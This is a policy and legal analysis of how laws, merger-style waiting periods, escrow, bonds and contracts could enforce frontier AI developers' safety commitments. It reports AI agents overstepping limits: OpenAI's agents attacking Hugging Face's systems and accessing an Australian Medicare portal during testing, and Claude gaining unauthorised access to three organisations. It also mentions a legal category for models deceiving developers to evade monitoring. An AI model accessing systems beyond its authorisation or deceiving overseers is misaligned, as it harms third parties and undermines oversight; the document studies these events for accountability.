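Missed procedures are the easiest triggers to prove. Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, so anyone can see on that day whether the report exists. But this trigger detects only a missing report, so a developer can avoid it by publishing a poor one. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor, and is the first law in the United States to do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit is annual, so a developer that skips a test the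 day after one audit may not be audited again for a year.

Corporate events are also easy to see, because other laws already require companies to announce them. But if a trigger names only one legal form, the parties can avoid it by choosing another. In 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license technology from Inflection, one of the seven companies that had affirmed the White House principles, and hired most of Inflection's staff without buying the company. Britain's competition authority decided that it could still review the arrangement as a merger, and then cleared it. A trigger for AI commitments should likewise depend on a deal's effect, for example "most of the research staff or the right to use the most capable model passes to another company".

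Resignations are public but hard to interpret, since people also leave for reasons such as pay. They may not be free to explain themselves either. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. A resignation is too ambiguous to stop a release, but it could trigger a smaller step. For example, if the head of safety testing leaves in the 60 days before a release, an outside lawyer could interview them before the release goes ahead.

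Whistleblowers can report what they saw if the law protects them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to Senate Bill 53 narrowed the group of whistleblowers it covers. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, legislators removed contractors, who may include the outside testers most likely to notice a skipped test. Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who reported and quarterly summaries for the directors. Employees there can also use a hotline run by the attorney general. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

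### What the laws make developers report

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been hurt. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

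According to the committee's analysis, amendments to the California bill limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

| | California, Senate Bill 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to report | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
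| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Rules since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

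The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes California's two deadlines. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York kept its shorter deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state gave its financial regulator broad power to write detailed rules. The regulator could therefore add clearer triggers without waiting for the legislature.

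The European definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to property, health or fundamental rights. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines that run from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

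California imposes one duty on large AI developers that applies before any incident. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. This covers unreleased models. But a developer may set a different schedule if it is reasonable, and the summaries are confidential, so a donor, customer or journalist cannot tell whether one is late.

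### How long discovery took in 2026

The year's incidents offer a rare measurement of D, the time from a breach to its discovery.

| | Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Access to an Australian Medicare data portal by an OpenAI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Began on 8 July, peaked from 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July, after 12 days | By 12 August, after up to 54 days |
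| Authorities knew | By 16 July, after 8 days at most, from Hugging Face | Notice sent on 10 September, after 83 days, by OpenAI |

The July dates for the attack itself come from OpenAI, as reported by Fortune (2026). Hugging Face had told law enforcement by the time it published a notice on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI found part of the activity on 19 July and realised the next day that it was the same attack. Hugging Face therefore went to the authorities at least four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

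The Australian incident took longer because no victim noticed it. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company's security team had documented it by 12 August but waited 29 days to tell the agency, and then wrote to an inbox for public tips. Agency staff opened the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the message arrived. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

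A deadline that runs from discovery would have made little difference to most of that delay. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare incident 15 days after 12 August, the authorities would have heard on day 69:

54 + 15 = 69

New York's stricter 72-hour rule would have set the reporting deadline 12 days earlier, on day 57, but would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A duty to search the logs of every agent run within seven days, followed by a 72-hour deadline, could have brought the report to day 10. It would also remove an incentive not to look, because under a rule triggered by discovery, developers that search less have fewer deadlines to meet. OpenAI did search and reported what it found, but a less careful company would have had nothing to report.

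None of this was a clear breach of California's reporting duty. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, testified at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. LawAI considers it far from clear whether a report was required. The answer depends on the fourth category, where OpenAI could invoke the exception for tests. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. A lawyer for the state could reply that the test was designed to test hacking, not to make a model deceive its own developer.

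The law thus did not clearly cover the best-known AI incident of its first year. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A simpler trigger would be any unauthorised access by a developer's model to someone else's computer system. It would have covered both incidents in the table without anyone counting injuries, and the system's owner could report the access if the developer did not.

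Such a definition still needs a lower limit on what must be reported, because software constantly interacts with other people's systems and a duty to report every failed login would drown out the few reports that matter. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed to the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents are serious enough to report.

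### Complaints and inquiries so far

Senate Bill 53 has no systematic way to check whether developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The first public accusation of noncompliance came from a watchdog that reads developers' documents.

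In February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in violation of its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but announced no case. The group's September complaint, about risk tiers that OpenAI had promised but not published, is stronger because a missing tier is easier to prove than a misread rule. Neither complaint had led to an announced penalty by early December.

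The European Commission was quicker to use its powers. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, access models for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and tests in which Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

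*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December, about five months after the attack, the Commission was assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The companies also have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. The lawyers who doubt this have a serious point, because a law whose triggers start at release is a poor fit for agents that escape before then.

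### Notice and wait: the merger model

Competition law solved a similar problem in the 1970s. By May 1957, El Paso Natural Gas had bought nearly all the shares of another pipeline company, and the US government sued in July. By the time a court could act, the two companies had combined their operations. The Supreme Court ruled against the merger in 1964, but the businesses did not separate until 1974.

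The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a merger above a certain size (about $130 million in 2026) to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, pay a fee and wait, usually for 30 days, before closing the deal. If neither agency objects, the deal can go ahead. An agency that needs more time can send a second request for documents, and the companies must then wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. To stop the deal after that, the agency has to ask a judge for an injunction.

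In the timing condition, the notice makes D negative, and O is zero during the statutory wait because the wait has the same effect as an interim order. Slow answers also hurt the companies, since a firm that takes 90 days to produce its documents delays its own closing by 90 days, whereas a developer that is slow to answer a subpoena can release models in the meantime.

OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before a change of control, but that period does not extend if the attorney general's questions are still unanswered. A clause extending it would require OpenAI to answer them before going ahead with the change.

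Companies usually obey merger waiting periods because the penalties grow by the day. The American maximum is more than $50,000 a day, and in January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had taken control of the target's business before the waiting period ended. The rule must also cover the deal. In 2021 the gene-sequencing company Illumina bought Grail, a maker of cancer tests, while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. The Commission fined Illumina €432 million, but had to withdraw the fine after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no authority to review the merger.

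For model weights, a similar rule would require a developer to file its test results 30 days before publication. A reviewer could ask once for more information, and the developer could publish when the time ran out. The weights would remain private during the review, which no existing American AI statute guarantees. The comparison has limits, because a merger needs lawyers, banks and a formal closing, while a developer can publish weights with one upload, and internal use has no closing date. The reviewer would also need staff who can interpret the results. The merger agencies have had decades to build such a staff, and they send second requests in only a few percent of deals.

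### What a false alarm costs

A pause costs money even when the alarm turns out to be false. A trigger is worth having if:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that an alarm is real, L is the loss that the pause would avoid, and C is the cost of the delay. Take the developer that loses $2 million a day from a delayed release, and a trigger that imposes a 30-day wait. C is $60 million. For L, use $1 billion, the level of property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the California statute:

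p × $1 billion > $60 million

p > 6%

So the pause pays if more than about one alarm in 17 is real. Whether a test reaches that standard depends heavily on how often it flags safe models. Suppose 5 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It raises an alarm for 4.5 dangerous models on average and 99.5 safe ones:

p = 4.5 / (4.5 + 99.5) ≈ 4.3%

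The test looks accurate, but it fails the 6% standard because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. If the test's designers halve the false alarm rate to 5%, p rises to about 8.3%, which is enough to justify the pause.

There is another way to get the same result without a better test. Copy the merger agencies and make the first wait short. Suppose every alarm stops the release for 10 days, which costs $20 million, and that a quick review in that time clears nine out of ten false alarms and no real ones. Only the remaining cases wait another 20 days:

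| For every 1,000 models | One 30-day wait | 10 days, then 20 more if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 104 | 104 |
| Cases that wait the full 30 days | 104 | About 14 |
| Total cost of delay | $6.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Loss avoided | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The same test now saves more than it costs. The calculation also shows why a resignation can justify an interview but not a halt. If only one such resignation in 1,000 reflects a real danger of this size, the expected loss (p × L) is $1 million, which is far more than a lawyer's fee for an interview and far less than the cost of a 30-day delay.

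These results depend on the loss L, which nobody can measure. If L is $20 billion, the threshold for p falls to 0.3%, and even the first test passes easily. Each side can therefore pick the figure that suits it, which is a good reason to set the trigger before a particular release is at stake. The formula also leaves out the fact that people stop taking an alarm seriously after it has been wrong 20 times.

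Developers have a reason to set their own triggers too loosely: they pay all of C but only part of L, since much of the loss would fall on other people. A developer that expected to bear a tenth of a $1 billion loss would pause voluntarily only when p exceeded 60%. Penalties are supposed to close that gap, but a $1 million fine does not, because a developer certain to pay it would still save $59 million by skipping the wait. A European fine of 3% on a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, enough to deter the same developer if it saw more than a 10% chance of paying in full.

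### The free-speech challenge

A trigger that depends on disclosure works only if the state may compel the disclosure. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI, contests this. On 29 December 2025 it sued to block California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, discriminates against its viewpoint, destroys its trade secrets and is too vague.

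The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says the result may depend on which test the appeals judges choose. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The trial judge applied an intermediate test, which asks whether the state has a valid interest in the information. California wants the most lenient test and argues that consumers need accurate information to decide what to buy. A broad ruling for SpaceXAI could also endanger the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Opponents of the suit think that is unlikely, but say even unsuccessful challenges could suspend laws at unpredictable times.

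California has a good precedent in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers state in their advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. The Court held that the state could require purely factual, uncontroversial information about a service if the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception. SpaceXAI can cite X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because those parts compelled the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

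Incident reports seem closer to the factual disclosures that states can require in lawyers' advertisements. The date a model entered someone else's system is a fact, and the developer reports it to an agency, not to the public. A developer's duty to explain its whole approach to catastrophic risk is more open to a First Amendment challenge, although Senate Bill 53 lets the developer choose that approach. Drafters who want a trigger to survive such a challenge should require dates, test names and test results, but not opinions.

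A waiting period before publication is harder to defend if judges treat model weights as speech, because American courts distrust any rule that requires permission to publish. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for such a rule. The censor had to grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and carried the burden of proof in court. A wait modelled on merger control could meet those conditions if the legislature capped the time for the second request. A developer that agreed to the same wait in a contract would have much less ground for complaint, because the state would not have imposed the wait.

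## Escrow and contracts that bind a developer in advance

A developer can agree by contract to a waiting period that a state might not be able to impose. In a pre-commitment contract, the parties agree in advance on the consequences of a breach. The promise is more reliable if the developer has already handed something over, as in an escrow, where a neutral holder keeps money, documents, shares or code and releases them on stated conditions.

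### How software escrow works

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records in a program licensed from a small software company. The hospital does not have the source code, the text that programmers need to repair the program, so nobody can fix it if the company closes. The company (the depositor) places the source code with an escrow agent, who will release it to the hospital (the beneficiary) if the company stops supporting the product. All three sign the agreement.

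The deposit should include everything a stranger would need to rebuild the program, such as instructions, passwords and a list of the other companies' tools it uses. The company updates the deposit with each major version. In the cheapest verification, the agent checks only that the files are there and can be opened. In the most thorough, the agent builds the program from the deposit and compares it with the one the hospital uses. A beneficiary that pays only for the cheapest check may not learn until the deposit is released that much of the code is missing.

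To obtain the code, the hospital tells the agent in writing that a release condition has occurred. The agent forwards the letter to the company, which typically has about ten business days to object. If the company doesn't object, the agent releases the code. If it does, the agent normally keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or judge decides. An objection can therefore turn a two-week process into a long dispute, unless the contract sets a short deadline for resolving objections.

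A release condition such as "no technical support for 30 days" is safer than one triggered by bankruptcy, because American bankruptcy law often disregards a clause that takes effect merely because a company has filed for bankruptcy. However, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee keep its rights to the technology, including rights under an escrow agreement.

### What an AI developer could deposit

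| Deposit | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a bond | Makes a breach expensive | Does not stop the breach |
| Shares or voting rights | Changes who runs the company after a breach | New directors need time to act |
| Safety evidence | Shortens discovery and preparation | Covers only what the developer deposits |
| A digital fingerprint of the weights | Proves which version the testers saw | Reveals nothing about safety |
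| The weights themselves | Lets somebody else test or run the model | Theft, and the developer keeps its own copy |

A money deposit has to be large enough to change the decision. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait cost a developer $60 million. If it thinks that there is only a 50% chance of losing its deposit after a breach, the deposit must exceed:

$60 million / 0.5 = $120 million

The developer could buy a bond instead of setting that much cash aside. At a 1% annual fee, a $120 million bond would cost $1.2 million a year. If the developer breaks its promise, the bonding company pays and then tries to recover the money from the developer, so the company has its own reason to check that the developer is complying.

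A developer's shares are poor security for its commitments, because an accident that gave rise to a claim would also lower their value. Voting rights are more useful. The New York Stock Exchange expects preferred shares, which pay fixed dividends, to let their holders elect at least two directors once the company has missed six quarterly payments. A developer's certificate of incorporation could similarly let a safety trust appoint two directors after the company misses a test. They would arrive too late to stop the release that the test was meant to precede, but they could see internal records before the next one.

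Putting safety evidence in escrow would shorten D and P, the times to discover a breach and to prepare a case, the most. The developer would deposit test results and activity logs as it produced them, so nobody could rewrite them later. The escrow agent would release them to an attorney general or another named person after a trigger. But OpenAI already had the logs of the Medicare incident and took weeks to find it, so the contract should also require paying someone to read the deposited records.

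In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's voluntary steps as ones it hoped "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can probably withdraw the evaluators' access without owing anyone anything.

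Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two rivals negotiated a deal to test each other's models but dropped it at the contract stage.

### Why model weights are the hardest deposit

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Every extra holder gives thieves another place to look. If a developer and an escrow agent each had a 5% chance of losing the file in a year, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be:

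1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

The agent would also need security as good as the developer's, and few escrow companies defend themselves against foreign intelligence services.

Possessing a copy of a model also achieves less than possessing ordinary software. The hospital wants the code so that it can keep using the program, but an enforcer usually wants the developer to quit using or sharing a model, and a copy in the agent's vault doesn't stop that. Releasing the weights as a punishment would cause the harm that the contract should prevent.

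A finished model that awaits release is a partial exception. The developer could encrypt the weights and split the key into three parts, any two of which unlock them. It would keep one part and give the others to the agent and an outside tester, so it could not decrypt the weights alone. But it would also have to delete every unencrypted copy, and nobody can prove that it has done so. The scheme doesn't work for a model in training either, because the developer needs constant access to the weights.

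For most purposes, a developer can deposit a hash of the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer deposits the hash on the day of a test, it can later prove, without exposing the weights, that it released the version the testers saw. But even a harmless correction changes the hash, so the contract has to specify which changes require a new test.

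### What coal mining shows about bonds

The United States requires this kind of advance security for surface coal mines under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. Before a company starts a mine, it must post a bond large enough for the government to restore the land if the company does not. The regulator can return up to 60% once the company has refilled and reshaped the site, and more after plants have taken root. It keeps the rest for at least five years after the last planting, or ten in dry regions.

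A mining company can't start work until the money is available, and it recovers the money only by finishing the job. The government therefore doesn't have to prove in advance that a particular company will abandon its mine.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that regulators held about $10.2 billion in such security. The system's best-known weakness was self-bonding, which let a large company promise to pay from its own funds. Several of the biggest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, when coal prices were low. One of them, Alpha Natural Resources, had $411 million in self-bonds in Wyoming. The state settled in bankruptcy for a priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of that amount. The company that took over the mines later provided outside bonds, so Wyoming escaped the loss.

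Bonds can also be too small. Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, estimated in 2021 that restoring modern mines in seven eastern states would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion, and that about $3.8 billion in bonds was available. On those figures, the bonds would cover 39% to 51% of the cost.

An AI bond should come from an outside company, because a developer's own promise is worth least when the developer is in trouble. Setting the amount is harder, because engineers can estimate the cost of restoring land, but nobody can estimate the cost of recovering stolen model weights. A bond works better as security for a definite step, such as depositing a test report before release, than for a promise that nothing will go wrong. It also needs a regulator who will refuse permission without it, and no American regulator has that power over AI models.

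### Clauses that shorten the wait for an order

A contract can remove some of the questions that would otherwise lengthen O, the wait for an effective order.

**Agreed irreparable harm.** The parties can state in the contract that a breach would cause harm that money cannot repair. Delaware's courts usually accept such a clause as proof. Martin Marietta, a building materials company, used confidential information from merger talks with its rival Vulcan to launch a hostile bid. In 2012 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the bid for four months, and held that the companies' agreement about irreparable harm was sufficient proof of it. Federal judges are more sceptical. In Dominion Video v. EchoStar (2004), a federal appeals court overturned an injunction in a dispute between two satellite television companies because such a clause alone did not prove irreparable harm.

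Musk's 2025 request to stop OpenAI's conversion would still have failed with such a clause, because the judge doubted that he had a trust or a contract to enforce.

The parties can also agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach, known as liquidated damages, which avoids a long argument about losses. American courts enforce the sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a penalty. In Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan (1998), a lender charged borrowers six months' interest for repaying early, but only if they had made a late payment. The California Supreme Court struck down the charge because it bore no reasonable relation to the harm from a late payment. Courts can uphold large sums, as the Delaware Supreme Court did in Brazen v. Bell Atlantic (1997) with a $550 million fee for abandoning a merger, about 2% of Bell Atlantic's market value.

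The rule against contractual penalties severely limits contracts about public safety. Suppose a developer would save $60 million by not waiting for a promised test, while its customer would lose $5 million by paying for its own test and delaying a product. The customer could justify a payment of only about $5 million. Courts count the customer's loss and not the public's, so a sum large enough to deter the developer may be an unenforceable penalty. A legislature can require a larger bond because it is not estimating a private loss, so the rule does not apply.

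The drafters could instead call the $120 million a fee for early release. In Blank v. Borden (1974), the California Supreme Court enforced a fee that a homeowner owed a broker for withdrawing a house from sale, because the contract gave the owner a real choice. A developer that paid such a fee would not be in breach, so a claimant would have no grounds for an injunction. A court may take even an ordinary liquidated damages clause as a sign that money is an adequate remedy, so the drafters should state in the contract that payment does not replace a court order.

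**Consent judgments.** Parties already in court can write their settlement as a judgment for the judge to sign. If the developer later breaks it, the claimant can ask the same judge to enforce it, through contempt if necessary, without starting a new case. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California is not backed by a consent judgment, but the state's November lawsuit could end in one. The parties need a genuine case because California courts no longer enter judgments that a debtor confesses to in advance.

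The Federal Trade Commission has a similar tool, a settlement order that carries penalties. Facebook accepted one over privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. Such an order does not shorten D, even when the penalty is large. Facebook agreed to pay 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of users.

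**Emergency arbitration.** In arbitration, the parties let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Ordinary cases take months, so the main arbitration bodies appoint emergency arbitrators, who can act before the full panel exists.

| Rules | Time to appoint the arbitrator | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Chamber of Commerce | 24 hours | 5 days |
| Singapore International Arbitration Centre | 24 hours | 14 days, with a temporary order possible within a day |
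| International Chamber of Commerce | Normally 2 days | 15 days |
| American Arbitration Association | 1 business day | No fixed limit |

These periods can have exceptions, and the arbitration body may first need to check the application. In the invented case from the first section, the claimant filed on day 81 and needed an order before day 100. The two fixed limits at Stockholm and the International Chamber of Commerce give:

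Stockholm: 81 + 1 + 5 = 87

International Chamber of Commerce: 81 + 2 + 15 = 98

But an arbitrator cannot jail or fine anybody for contempt. If the developer ignores the order, the claimant has to ask a judge to confirm it. In 2013, an emergency arbitrator ordered Yahoo to resume moving its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system. Microsoft asked a federal judge in New York to confirm the order, and the judge did so about a week later. Another seven days would bring the Stockholm case to day 94, still in time, and the International Chamber of Commerce case to day 105, five days too late.

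Arbitration also has drawbacks for the public. Hearings are usually private, and the order binds only those who agreed to arbitrate. The contract should let the claimant go straight to a judge if a release is only days away. California law allows this when an arbitrator's decision would otherwise come too late to be useful.

A contract can include the tolling terms from the start and name any outsider who may enforce it. For written contracts worth at least $100,000, Delaware also lets the parties agree to allow up to 20 years to sue.

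### A model clause and its weak points

Here is a short version for a developer, an escrow agent, an outside tester and a charity that acts as guardian:

> 1. A "Covered Model" is any model that the Developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model derived from one.
> 2. The Developer will not give the weights of a Covered Model to anyone outside the company until 14 days after the Tester deposits a signed report on that version with the Agent.
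> 3. The Developer will deposit the fingerprint and test records of each Covered Model within three days of creating them. The Agent will tell the Guardian at once if a deposit is late.
> 4. A breach of paragraph 2 causes irreparable harm. An emergency arbitrator or a court may order the Developer to keep the weights private, and the Guardian need not post a bond.
> 5. After a breach of paragraph 2, the Agent will pay the Guardian $5 million from the Developer's deposit, in addition to any order.
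> 6. The Guardian may enforce this agreement. Until 31 December 2029, nobody may change or end it without the Guardian's consent and 90 days' public notice. The Guardian may not accept any other payment from the Developer.

The Guardian has to give something in return, because American courts do not normally enforce a bare promise. It could, for example, agree to pay for part of the testing. It also needs donors to pay its lawyers, because paragraph 6 bars other payments from the developer. Without donations, it would be unable to use its rights.

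Paragraph 2 covers only sharing the weights outside the company, so it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. It is also too strict as written, because a developer that trains its models in another company's data centre has already put the weights on that company's machines. The drafters would need an exception for cloud providers, and the developer would have a reason to make that exception broad.

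The clause requires only a report, so the developer may still publish the weights 14 days later even if the tester finds that the model can help to build a biological weapon. The drafters could require the tester's approval, but the tester would then face heavy pressure and perhaps a lawsuit from the developer. As written, the clause gives an attorney general 14 days to read the report and go to court.

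The $5 million will not deter a developer that expects to save $60 million, and the Guardian would need evidence of a loss of about $5 million to justify even that sum. The main protection is the order under paragraph 4, which works only if the Guardian acts before the upload. The warning in paragraph 3 would help because the Guardian would learn of a missing report when the deadline passed, rather than from an employee two months later.

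### Advance commitments that AI developers have made

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI made this promise because it feared a race that left no time for safety precautions. The details would be set in "case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

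The promise in OpenAI's Charter is incomplete as a contract. It has no named partner, no one to judge which projects are value-aligned, and no method for estimating the chance of success. A developer has to stop only if it admits that it is behind, so one that believes it is ahead never has to. OpenAI has not announced any agreement of the kind the Charter mentions.

The Charter once had more legal support. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's former operating agreement put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The 2025 recapitalisation replaced the structure which that agreement governed. The California Attorney General (2025) then required the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and at the Delaware Attorney General's request the company agreed to use those principles, according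 to Delaware News (2025).

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls this an important concession but notes that the promise to stop and assist is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to appear to be legally binding. Under California's wording, OpenAI would clearly be in breach if it took the Charter off its website, but a breach would be much harder to show if it left the Charter up and kept competing. Delaware's wording gives an enforcer more grounds to argue a breach, though "using the principles" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

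*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, is a new list that does not repeat the 2018 promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods in which it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further, and that it had to be prepared to change its positions. That is sensible when the science is uncertain, but it also makes the 2018 promise risky to rely on.

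In September 2023, Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives voting rights to outside trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. If the trustees think the board is neglecting the mission, they can replace the directors they chose as those seats come up, without a lawsuit.

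The trust chooses board members but does not approve individual releases. When Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, its policy required the company only to consult the trustees. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust did not give the percentage required, so outsiders could not judge how much protection the trust offered. Anthropic's move to sell shares to the public should make the terms clearer, since investors will want to know who controls the board.

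The third idea is about profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits, which the paper measures against the output of the whole world. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company has promised half of any annual profit above 1% of it. If it earned $2 trillion, it would owe:

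0.5 × ($2 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $400 billion

The proposal depends on securing the promise early. While such profits are unlikely, the promise costs shareholders little and brings goodwill, so directors can justify it. Once the profits are near, the company has a strong incentive to get out of it. OpenAI's profit caps were a version of this promise. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* says the caps might ultimately have delivered trillions of dollars. The recapitalisation removed them before they had paid the nonprofit anything on that scale.

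### Agreements to slow down together

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing it. The obvious solution is a contract in which each developer promises to slow down if the others do, but this is also the contract most likely to break American competition law.

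Amodei raised the issue publicly in an essay of 12 September 2026. He proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, then said that the leading companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

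Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They argue that a joint slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they also do not object to the companies asking the government to regulate them.

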